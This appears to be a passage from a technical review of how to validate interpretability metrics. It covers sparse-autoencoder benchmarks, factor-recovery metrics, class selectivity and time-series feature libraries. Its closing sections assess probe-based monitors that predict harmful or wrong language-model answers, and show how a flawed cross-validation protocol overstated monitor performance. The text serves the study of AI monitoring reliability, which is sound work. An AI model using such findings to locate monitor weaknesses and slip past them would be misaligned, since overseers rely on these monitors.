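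The formula for $H$ suggests two other influences to check, the trace's length and the variety of its vocabulary. If the hidden states followed a random walk, $H$ would double when the trace became four times as long. $H$ would also rise whenever the trace covered more varied material, because different words produce different hidden states. If $H$ correlates at 0.7 with variety of vocabulary, and hesitation by definition has nothing to do with vocabulary, then at least 0.7², or 49%, of the reliable variance in $H$ is irrelevant. If $H$ also correlates at 0.5 with disagreement between restarts, a tentative lower limit for the share due to hesitation is 0.5², or 25%, and the upper limit is 51%. Cronbach and Meehl use this calculation for a test of creativity. It would not work for length, since hesitation may itself make a trace longer.

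On the causal account, the researcher also needs an idea of what hesitation is inside the network, such as two candidate answers gaining and losing support as the text goes on. The researcher can then give the model evidence that is either evenly balanced or one-sided, in prompts of the same length and style. This is a better experiment than adding noise to the hidden states, which raises $H$ by construction whether or not the model is undecided. The model will write different text after the two kinds of prompt, and that alone could change $H$, so the researcher can feed in the same written trace after both and compute $H$ on the shared tokens only. Audits of metrics on synthetic data also set the property in advance.

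Even if a metric passes all these checks, its values may support only an ordering. Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, and Joel Michell has long objected that psychologists assume their attributes are quantities without testing whether they are. A trace with twice the $H$ of another may be more hesitant, but nobody has shown that it is meaningful to call it twice as hesitant.

The concept may also have to change. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects for a single number to capture. Suppose $H$ rises when the evidence is balanced but does not predict changes of answer. Hesitation might then be two things, such as indecision between answers and repeated checking of one answer, and $H$ might track only the first. Splitting the concept would be reasonable, and epistemic iteration is supposed to work this way. But the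 researcher would have drawn the new distinction to fit the old traces, so it would need testing on new ones.

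## Which tests show that a metric tracks its target?

A known-answer test checks whether a metric gives the right score on an artificial case in which researchers set the property themselves. They can often build such a case even when nobody knows the property's true value in real data, such as how much a model hesitated in a given reasoning trace.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give an example with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active on the first three, so its correct description is "pet". The table compares three metrics for how well a description fits the neuron.

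| Description | Share of active pictures that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap (pictures in both groups divided by pictures in either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap identifies "pet". The first metric gives a perfect score to "animal", which is too general, and the second gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific.

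Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that work for any such metric. One test randomly deletes half of the correct labels, and the other adds incorrect ones. The score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics they examined passed both, including overlap and Pearson correlation.

AUROC was one of the metrics that failed, because it barely changes when labels for a rare property are deleted. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs have the property and the neuron ranks all 100 above the rest, for an AUROC of 1. Deleting half of the labels turns 50 positives into negatives. These are only 50 of 9,950 negatives, so the AUROC falls to 0.997, while the overlap falls to 0.5. If 50 of 100 inputs had the property, the same deletion would lower the AUROC to 0.83, so the problem is much smaller when inputs with and without the property are both common.

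### Does a representation recover what generated the data?

Larger known-answer tests exist for metrics of factor recovery, which compare a representation with the factors, the quantities that generated the data. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. An encoder network turns sensor recordings of the circuit into a list of numbers, called codes, without being told the factors.

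In the strict sense, the encoder recovers the factors if each code is a rescaled copy of one factor, in any order. In a weaker sense, it recovers them even if each code mixes several factors, as long as a linear formula can undo the mixing. Such a mixed representation is called entangled, and it loses no information, but no single code is enough to determine the temperature.

Three metrics are common in this field. For factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ and codes $\hat{z}_1, \dots, \hat{z}_m$:

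- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code so that the absolute correlations are as high as possible overall, and averages them: $\frac{1}{d}\max_{\pi}\sum_j |\text{corr}(z_j, \hat{z}_{\pi(j)})|$.
- $R^2$ is the share of the factors' variance that a regression can predict from all the codes together, tested on new samples.
- DCI disentanglement trains a probe to predict each factor and records how important each code is to each prediction. If $p_i$ is how code $i$'s importance divides among the factors, and $H$ is entropy, the code's score is $1 - H(p_i)/\log d$. This is 1 if the code helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The final score is an average that gives more weight to more important codes.

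Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 in this area, of which 25 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI. To test the metrics, they computed the codes directly from random factors instead of training encoders, so a wrong score could not be due to failed training. These are five of their nine types of encoder.

| Encoder | Codes | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | A rescaled copy of each factor | Perfect recovery |
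| Entangled | Linear mixtures of all the factors | Recovery only in the weaker sense |
| Incomplete | Copies of some factors | Poor, unless the missing factors were redundant |
| Distributed | Several codes per factor, such as its sine and cosine | Recoverable from groups of codes |
| Noise | Random numbers | No recovery |

### How the recovery metrics fail

When the factors are correlated, MCC can mistake an entangled encoder for a perfect one. Take two factors with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and an encoder whose codes are $z_1 + 0.8z_2$ and $0.8z_1 + z_2$. The MCC is

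$$\frac{1+0.8\rho}{\sqrt{1.64+1.6\rho}},$$

which is 0.78 for independent factors, 0.90 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.9. The encoder is the same each time. If the two factors nearly always move together, a mixture of them correlates highly with both. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for an entangled encoder.

$R^2$ is 1 for both the copy and the entangled encoder, whatever the correlation, so it avoids this problem but cannot show whether recovery is strict. DCI can, but it falls to nearly zero with even moderate mixing, so an encoder that has kept all the information can score much like one that has kept none.

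An encoder that copies one of ten independent factors and drops the other nine still has an MCC of 1, because Joshi and colleagues' version averages only over the pairs it can form. $R^2$ correctly falls to about 0.1. Their paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI. According to its summary, DCI stays perfect when nine of ten factors are lost. A proof supports this for large samples, since a factor that no code predicts has almost no importance and drops out of the average. But in the description of the experiment, DCI falls steadily as factors disappear. The difference may come from the software. Some probes scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even when they cannot predict that factor. With only one code left, that code would then be equally important for all ten factors, and DCI would be 0.

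An encoder can drop a factor without losing information if that factor can be computed from the ones it keeps. For example, voltage is current times resistance, so an encoder that keeps current and resistance can leave out voltage. $R^2$ and DCI detected a redundant factor when it depended on one other factor, but no metric did when it depended on two.

Extra codes make some scores too low and others too high. MCC fell from about 0.85 when the encoder spread each factor over two codes to 0.65 when it used ten, even though the factors were still fully recoverable. For an entangled encoder, DCI rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors, although the codes were just as mixed.

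Pure noise also gets a positive MCC. The correlation between a random code and a factor over $n$ samples is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and MCC picks the best match among $m$ codes. Joshi and colleagues estimate the resulting score as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}},$$

or 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples. With half as many codes as samples, they actually measured 0.83, which they attribute to the small samples. They warn against MCC whenever there is more than one code for every ten samples. Their formula, however, doesn't depend on that ratio alone. With 4,096 codes and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the estimate is only 0.05. With 4,096 codes and 300 samples it is 0.24. Their other recommendation is safer, which is to run the metric on noise with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples. This serves the same purpose as the shuffled pairings used to calibrate similarity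 metrics.

None of the metrics passed every test, though $R^2$ came closest, so the choice of metric depends on the claim. Researchers can report $R^2$ if they claim that the factors can be predicted from the representation. If they claim that each code stands for one factor, they need another metric and have to check that the factors are not strongly correlated. Joshi and colleagues tested only encoders they had constructed, so their results show which errors are possible, but not how often they occur with trained networks.

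### An audit of metrics for sparse autoencoders

For a language model, nobody has a list of the true factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find them. It turns a hidden state $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, called latents, nearly all of which are zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

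Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the latents to zero. Training adjusts the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few latents active. Researchers hope each latent will then correspond to one feature the model uses, such as "this text is in French".

Since the true features are unknown, researchers use indirect metrics to compare SAEs. SAEBench, a standard suite, includes many of these metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench evaluations.

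| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a probe predicts a label, such as a text's language, from only $k$ latents |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of five and a more carefully tuned probe |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much of a probe's bias disappears after setting to zero the $N$ latents most closely linked to it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether setting to zero the $N$ latents that matter most for one class harms that class's probe more than the others |
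| Autointerp | How well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and leaves the others alone |

The audit tested whether each score stays the same when only the random seed changes, improves as an SAE trains, and agrees with the ground truth on synthetic data.

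### Repeating the measurement

Chanin ran every evaluation five times on the same SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2b, using a different random seed each time. Any variation in the score was therefore noise from the evaluation.

| Metric | Standard deviation | Mean | Standard deviation relative to mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
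| RAVEL, other attributes unchanged | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.003 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, intended attribute changed | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
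| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 0.05 level. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}s$. The threshold would be 1.96 times that if $s$ were known, but Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, so the multiplier is 2.78 and the threshold is about $3.93s$.

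The percentages can be misleading. TPP at $N=50$ looks eight times as noisy as RAVEL's score for changing the intended attribute because TPP's mean is close to zero, but their standard deviations are almost the same. Adding 1 to every TPP score would lower the percentage to about 2% without making the metric any better at comparing SAEs. How well it compares them depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences between the SAEs' scores.

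### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Chanin measured those differences by training four SAEs that varied only in one setting of the training method, each from three random seeds, and scoring them at nine points during training. Some of the variance in a metric's scores comes from the setting, some from the seed and some from changes during a run. Chanin counted a metric as informative if the setting accounted for more than 20% of the total variance, a threshold that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand tries.

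Only seven of 34 metrics passed. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The others were sae-probes with one or five latents and RAVEL's score for leaving other attributes unchanged. For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at their standard setting of $N=10$, each seed produced a different winner among the four SAEs, so the winner of a single run would have depended largely on the seed.

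The number seven depends on how one treats seeds and training time. For the RAVEL score, the setting accounted for 25% of the variance and the seed for 26%. Even if the setting had no effect, averages over three seeds would differ by about a third of that 26%, or 9%. A ratio of 25 to 9 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, so the evidence for this metric is weak. For TPP at $N=500$, by contrast, the setting accounted for only 5% of the variance, yet the winner was the same with every seed. Changes during training accounted for 94%, and at least part of that was a steady trend, not noise.

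Different metrics also ranked the four SAEs almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. In a separate set of four SAEs whose designs differed more, the average was 0.44. A benchmark that can distinguish very different designs may therefore be useless for choosing between small improvements, which is what researchers usually need it for.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

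Chanin trained the four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them throughout. Most metrics improved, but TPP and SCR got worse in some cases. TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents set to zero, though it rose at the standard setting of ten. SCR fell even at its standard setting for two of the four. The steeper decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, which over the whole run is well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031.

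Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign that the metric is wrong, because the metric would then rate an untrained SAE above a trained one. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since training improves reconstruction but could make an SAE worse in some other respect that the metric correctly detects. To rule that out, we need SAEs whose quality is known.

### Comparing the scores with known features

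Chanin used a synthetic model with 16,384 known feature directions. Each artificial hidden state was the sum of the few features active in it. To make the data more realistic, some features depended on others, and some were much more common than others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these states, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, each with only 4,096 latents.

There are two measures of true quality here. One matches the SAE's decoder directions to the real feature directions and averages the cosine similarities. The other checks whether each latent is active at the same times as its best-matching feature. The table gives each benchmark's rank correlation with both measures.

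| Benchmark | Correct directions | Correct timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, $k=1$ | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, $k=16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing for combined features, $k=16$ | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, and SCR at $N=500$ gave better SAEs lower scores. Chanin accepts a benchmark if it tracks either measure of quality, a lenient rule that gives every benchmark two chances. TPP at $N=500$ would pass, even though it declines during training, but a negative control gives a reason for doubt. Chanin also computed TPP for rare features that an SAE of this size was not expected to learn. A good metric should not track quality on those features, but TPP's correlation with quality was even higher there,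 at 0.71.

SCR failed a simpler known-answer test. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and at the standard setting SCR scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing was too easy a test to distinguish the trained SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all of them detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the true quality of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

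### Why a repeatable metric can measure the wrong thing

The sum of an SAE's encoder weights is perfectly repeatable and differs between SAEs. It would therefore pass any reliability test and might distinguish similar SAEs very well, but there is no reason to think it measures their quality. Chanin points out that any arbitrary deterministic function of the latents could do as well on these tests.

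In the audit, Chanin also shuffled the decoder rows of a real SAE for Gemma-2-2b, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. We can tell that the shuffled SAE is worse without knowing the model's true features. Yet its score on sae-probes, one of the most repeatable metrics in the suite, was 0.881 both before and after the shuffle. Sparse probing and autointerp scores hardly changed either, because all three metrics use only the encoder. SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores fell sharply because they depend on the decoder.

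Ignoring the decoder may be fine for someone who only wants to read information from the latents. But a high sae-probes score is not evidence that the decoder's directions are right, which matters to anyone who wants to use those directions to change the model's behaviour.

A second damaged SAE, with random weights and the usual number of active latents, scored 0.745 on sae-probes. The real one scored 0.881, so most of the apparent accuracy did not require a trained SAE. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, similarly describes SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

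### How far synthetic results carry over

A synthetic test is informative about a real model only as far as its data resemble the model's hidden states. Chanin's artificial hidden states are sums of separate features, which is what SAEs assume, but real hidden states may also contain structure that no such sum describes. A metric that fails under these favourable conditions is suspect everywhere, but passing doesn't show that it will work on a language model. Even a failure could come from a peculiarity of the synthetic data, so it helps if the metric also fails on a real model, as SCR did during training. Autointerp and RAVEL could not be tested this way because they need real text or a real language model.

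To test how stable the results were, Chanin made three versions of the synthetic model, in which features were active half as often, active one and a half times as often, or more variable in strength. The correlation between SCR at $N=10$ and the quality of the directions was 0.30, −0.10 and 0.90 in these versions, compared with 0.65 in the original. He argues that these differences are too large to be sampling noise. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary greatly by chance. Even a correlation of 0.90 is not significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. It is therefore still unclear whether SCR at its standard setting works for some kinds of data. Training more SAEs on each version could settle this, since each synthetic SAE took under half an hour to train.

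### Changing the property, then changing the metric

Correlation with known quality doesn't show what would happen under an intervention. An intervention test has two parts. First, the researcher changes the property and checks whether the metric changes. For example, the researcher might shuffle the decoder, or give a model balanced or one-sided evidence before the same reasoning trace. Then the researcher changes the metric's value inside the network and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

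The two parts support different conclusions. A metric can be an accurate indicator even if changing it has no effect on behaviour, just as a thermometer can be accurate even though raising its reading with a warm hand doesn't heat the room. The second part matters when someone claims that the network depends on what the metric measures.

Class selectivity is a good example, because many researchers once took it as an explanation of how image classifiers work. It measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of image:

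$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.3 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. It seems natural that a network would need such units to recognize dogs.

Early tests usually ablated (removed) single units from a trained network, and the results conflicted. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, explain why ablation can mislead. If several units carry the same information, removing one has little effect even if the information is essential. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units, because the rest of the network has learned to work with them.

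Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the metric during training. They added the term $-\alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$ to the loss, where $\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the average selectivity across the network, so a positive $\alpha$ pushes selectivity up and a negative one pushes it down. For each setting of $\alpha$, they trained 20 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset.

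| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from $\alpha=0$ |
| +5 | Increased | About 25% |

Cutting selectivity to a third did not reduce accuracy, and a smaller cut improved accuracy. In another network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only around 2%. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

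A network could pass this test and still have selectivity in combinations of units. If two units each respond to a mixture of dogs and cars, neither is very selective, but subtracting one from the other could give a selective signal. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network, but the layers nearest the output kept it in combinations of units. This makes sense because the output has to distinguish the classes.

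The experiment refuted the claim that a network needs selective single units to classify images well, but it did not show that the index fails to measure selectivity. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the lack of a drop, because an added penalty can change other things about training besides selectivity.

### What later experiments added

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks develop selective units if they do not need them. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and then fell in all but the last part of the network. When they suppressed selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start, the network ended up less accurate, but when they waited one epoch, it did about as well as an ordinary network. How much a metric matters can therefore depend on the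 stage of training.

The effect also depended on the layer. Removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle parts of the finished network, but more damage in the last part. Ranadive and colleagues also describe follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which higher selectivity protected networks against adversarial attacks (tiny input changes designed to cause errors), while lower selectivity protected them against naturally occurring distortions. Measuring only ordinary accuracy would have missed both effects.

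In language models, the size of the intervention matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing one unit hardly changed the model's predictions, because many units carried the same feature. It recommends removing the feature's direction from all of those units at once.

The effects of single units may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of neurons by removing them and recording how much worse the model predicted its own reasoning text. It then compared the rankings from two separate halves of the data. The rank correlation was 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons but only 0.059 for single neurons, so the single-neuron ranking was almost entirely noise. Interventions are also measurements, so a finding that one neuron has no effect means little if repeating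 the experiment gives a different ranking.

Selective units sometimes matter more than others. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as removing the same number of comparison neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

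Removing enough of a network always does damage, so a removal test needs a comparison group. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 0.5% of units most closely linked to grammar, which reduced performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units removed, the reductions were 15.17% and 12.72%. Removing 5% did more damage but gave much weaker evidence that the selected units were especially important for grammar.

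How researchers choose the units can also decide the result. A neuron may be highly active on Chinese text without contributing much to the model's predictions, so ranking neurons by activity selects different ones than ranking them by their estimated effect on the loss. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by estimated effect in 17 models and found neurons selective for Chinese in all of them, but no significant selectivity for English in 12. The only conclusion that held under both rankings was that most models have some language-specific structure. Which language the structure was specific to, and how cleanly it could be separated, depended on the ranking.

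## When is it sound to compute many metrics without a theory?

The tests in the previous section start from a metric that somebody has already chosen. Researchers who study time series often compute thousands of metrics instead, then use labelled data to select which ones to keep. This can be sound with the right checks, even though it resembles the searches that produce false findings. It also has some advantages over picking a metric by intuition.

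### The case for breadth

In *Highly comparative time-series analysis*, Fulcher, Little and Jones (2013) collected over 9,000 algorithms from many sciences and ran them on over 35,000 real and simulated time series. The resulting software, hctsa, turns any time series into more than 7,700 numbers, called features.

The main argument for doing this is that nobody knows in advance which feature will matter. A researcher who believes in smoothness will test smoothness and may never look at anything else. Take the series 0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, which jumps up and then drifts down, and its reverse, which drifts up and then drops. They have the same mean, standard deviation, mean step, second difference and lag-1 autocorrelation, and their slopes are both close to zero (0.06 and −0.06). But the average cubed step,

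$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}(x_{t+1}-x_t)^3,$$

is 4.8 for the first and −4.8 for the second, because cubing gives most of the weight to the one large jump and keeps its sign. Few people would think of this feature when studying hidden states, but a large library includes it.

A large library can also show that a metric isn't new. Fulcher and colleagues compare algorithms by their results on the same data, so a researcher can look up existing alternatives to a method. If a proposed "hesitation score" ranks time series in almost the same order as a standard measure of spread, researchers don't need a new name for it.

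When you compute many metrics, a useless one can score well by chance. With 15 correct and 15 incorrect answers, the best of 7,730 independent useless features would have an expected AUROC of about 0.9. In practice the figure is lower because many features are near-copies of each other. Henderson and Fulcher (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Time-Series Feature Sets*, ran seven feature libraries on 895 varied time series and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance in each library's features. TSFEL needed only four for its 390 features. hctsa needed about a quarter of the 895 possible components, so its thousands of features behave more like a couple of hundred, which is still a large number to search.

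### From 7,658 features to 22

Lubba, Sethi and colleagues (2019), in *catch22*, reduced hctsa to a short list that anyone can reuse. *The Canonical Interval Forest (CIF) Classifier for Time Series Classification* (2020) gives the counts for the first two steps:

1. Starting from 7,658 features, remove the 766 that are sensitive to the mean or variance of a series.
2. Remove features that fail to compute on more than 80% of the datasets, for example because a series contains repeated or negative values. This leaves 4,791.
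3. Test each feature against chance on 93 classification tasks, and drop those that do no better than chance overall.
4. Rank the rest by how well they classify, and keep the best.
5. Group features that give similar results, and keep one from each of the 22 groups.

The third step is a lenient test. When a researcher combines evidence from 93 tasks, a feature needs only a slight relation to the classes to beat chance, so this step mostly removes features that are useless on every task. The ranking and grouping narrow the set more.

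The first step suited the archive that Lubba and colleagues used, where most series were already normalized and their means and variances carried no information. But in a series computed from hidden states, the level may be the most informative part. Features that ignore level and scale give identical values for the ramps 1 to 6 and 0 to 50. Users can add these two missing quantities back to get the set that *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) calls catch24.

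According to the abstract of *catch22*, going from 4,791 features to 22 cuts computation time about a thousandfold and lowers classification accuracy by 7% on average. Most of the experiments used data from the same archive as the feature selection, so the loss could be larger on unfamiliar data. *CompEngine* (2019) reports a check that doesn't use class labels. Distances between pairs of series computed from the 22 features correlate at 0.77 with distances computed from all of hctsa, so the smaller set keeps much of the structure, but far from all of it.

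For someone studying a language model, the greatest benefit of catch22 is that other people chose its features using other data. Their search over thousands of features didn't use the model's answers, so the researcher only has to correct for 22 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0023 for 22 tests and 0.0000065 for 7,730.

### Filtering features by their p-values

tsfresh, a popular Python library, takes a different approach and selects features afresh for each problem. It computes hundreds of features (783 in a recent version), tests each one separately for a relation with the label, and applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. With 783 tests and a permitted false discovery rate of 5%, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.000009 to count on its own.

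The filter protects against chance but not against the other problems. If wrong answers are longer, every feature that correlates with length will pass. Near-copies of a good feature will all pass too. And because the filter tests each feature separately, it can drop two features that are informative only together. Suppose answers are correct when features A and B are both high or both low, and incorrect otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone is related to correctness, although together they determine it.

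### How much does the choice of library matter?

Henderson and Fulcher (2026) compared six libraries on 124 classification problems. They split each problem's data into training and test sets in 30 different ways, and trained the same simple classifier on each library's features. They did not let the classifier select features, so the results compare the libraries' features and do not test tsfresh's filter.

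They report that 85.3% of the comparisons between two libraries were ties, meaning the difference was not significant. tsfresh did best, winning 29% of its comparisons, followed by tsfeatures and TSFEL with 18% each. These win rates are inconsistent with the reported share of ties. Each library takes part in a third of all comparisons, so the three leaders alone would have won 22% of them, leaving at most 78% for ties. Either way, ties were by far the most common result. catch22 had the lowest average score, even though its features had been chosen on data from the same archive. It still tied with the much larger tsfresh on about 60% of the problems.

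The exceptions are more informative than the averages. On a problem where the classes differ mainly in linear trend, the Kats library reached 65.7%, while the others averaged 98.1%. Kats measures how well a straight line fits a series but not the line's slope, so its features don't distinguish a steady rise from a steady fall. On a problem about beef samples, tsfresh reached 77.9% and the others averaged 51.7%, mostly because tsfresh includes 400 Fourier coefficients, which describe the waves that make up a series. A researcher who had used only a library without the right feature could have wrongly concluded that the classes were hard to separate.

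Henderson and Fulcher also tried a simple baseline of 101 quantiles, which describe how the values are distributed and ignore their order. This baseline beat all six libraries on four problems. Anyone who claims that the shape of a trajectory matters should therefore include a baseline that ignores the order of the values.

### Fifty-five features of a probe's output

Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's final answer would be harmful and recorded the probe's output at every token of the prompt and the reasoning trace. They asked whether the whole series of readings predicts harmfulness better than the usual single reading at the last token before the answer.

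They described each series with 55 features in six groups:

- overall statistics, such as the mean, maximum, variance and slope
- the shape of the trend, including its curvature and the largest fall from a peak
- averages for the first, middle and last third, and the changes between them
- jumps at the point where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- signal-processing measures, such as the number of peaks, the lag-1 autocorrelation and how often the series crosses its own mean
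- the position of the highest reading, and ratios between the reasoning and the prompt

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted from these features whether the answer would be harmful. For each of seven models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the forest on each of four safety datasets and tested it on each, which gives 112 combinations.

| AUROC of the single reading | Combinations | Average gain from trajectory features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
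|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | 0.217 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | 0.068 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or more | 49 | 0.000 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory features helped a great deal where the single reading was poor, but on average they didn't help where it was good. This is partly because a low starting score leaves more room for a gain. Some of the largest gains also start from an AUROC below 0.5, the level of random guessing. For Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis dataset, the single reading had an AUROC of 0.31 and the trajectory features 0.80, so the first 0.19 of the 0.49 gain only brings the score up to that level.

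The pattern is also hard to use, because finding out whether the single reading is poor on a new collection requires labeling part of it, and monitors are meant for collections without labels.

The 55 hand-made features may have been the product of a long search. Chrabąszcz and colleagues checked this by replacing them with catch22. On test data from the collection used for training, the two sets' scores differed by at most 0.007. On Aegis, catch22 was better for five of the seven models and practically equal for the other two, with an average AUROC of 0.829 against 0.816. This is probably the best evidence from work on language models for computing many metrics, because Lubba and colleagues had chosen the 22 features years earlier for unrelated kinds of data.

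Chrabąszcz and colleagues dropped the token count before training the classifier, but this doesn't rule out length as an explanation, because length can still enter through the features. For example, a reading that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 has a slope of 0.006 per token over 100 tokens and 0.0006 over 1,000.

### What cross-validation on the evaluation data hid

An earlier draft of the study also reported gains in mathematics. The classifier predicted whether the model's answer would be wrong, and trajectory features raised its AUROC by up to 0.17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation on the evaluation data. They trained the classifier on two-thirds of the GSM8K answers, tested it on the rest, and rotated until they had tested every answer.

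The classifier was not tested on answers it had trained on, but it had learned from GSM8K and the probe had not, so the comparison favoured the classifier. The draft also kept the best of three kinds of classifier for each result. Chrabąszcz and colleagues warned that the protocol gave a "diagnostic upper bound" on how much information the features contain, not the performance of a working monitor. It is more precisely an optimistic estimate, since more data or a better classifier could score higher.

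The optimism was large. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the classifier on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another, the features gave no improvement for any of the five Qwen and Llama models, and on GSM8K they did substantially worse than the single reading. Two Gemma models, whose single readings were weak, still gained on GSM8K, and the larger one also gained on MATH, a set of competition problems. Chrabąszcz and colleagues state that their earlier protocol had reversed the ordering.

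A milder change, training on six of the seven categories of MATH problems and testing on the seventh, gave an intermediate result. The average gain was 0.063, and the features helped in 38 of 49 cases. Only eight cases were significant after Holm's correction, and seven of those came from one model. New categories within a dataset are evidently an easier test than a new dataset.

### When fixed formulas were not enough

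Damirchi and colleagues began with a handful of formulas instead of thousands. They measured velocity, acceleration, jerk and curvature across layers, and tested whether any of them could separate correct from incorrect answers on four benchmarks. Velocity did best, but it beat the model's own choice of answer on only some benchmarks. The results were even less consistent in a second model.

Damirchi and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the rules for reading the formulas, which gave the formulas an advantage. This makes it easy to find a rule that works on one benchmark, so the failure to find one that worked on all four is fairly strong evidence against these formulas. Results were worse with only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens.

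Truth as a Trajectory concludes that the formulas discard too much, including the direction of each step. It instead keeps the full displacement vector $h_t^{\ell+1} - h_t^{\ell}$ for every token and layer and joins these vectors into one sequence. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence step by step, learns to classify the result. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 steps.

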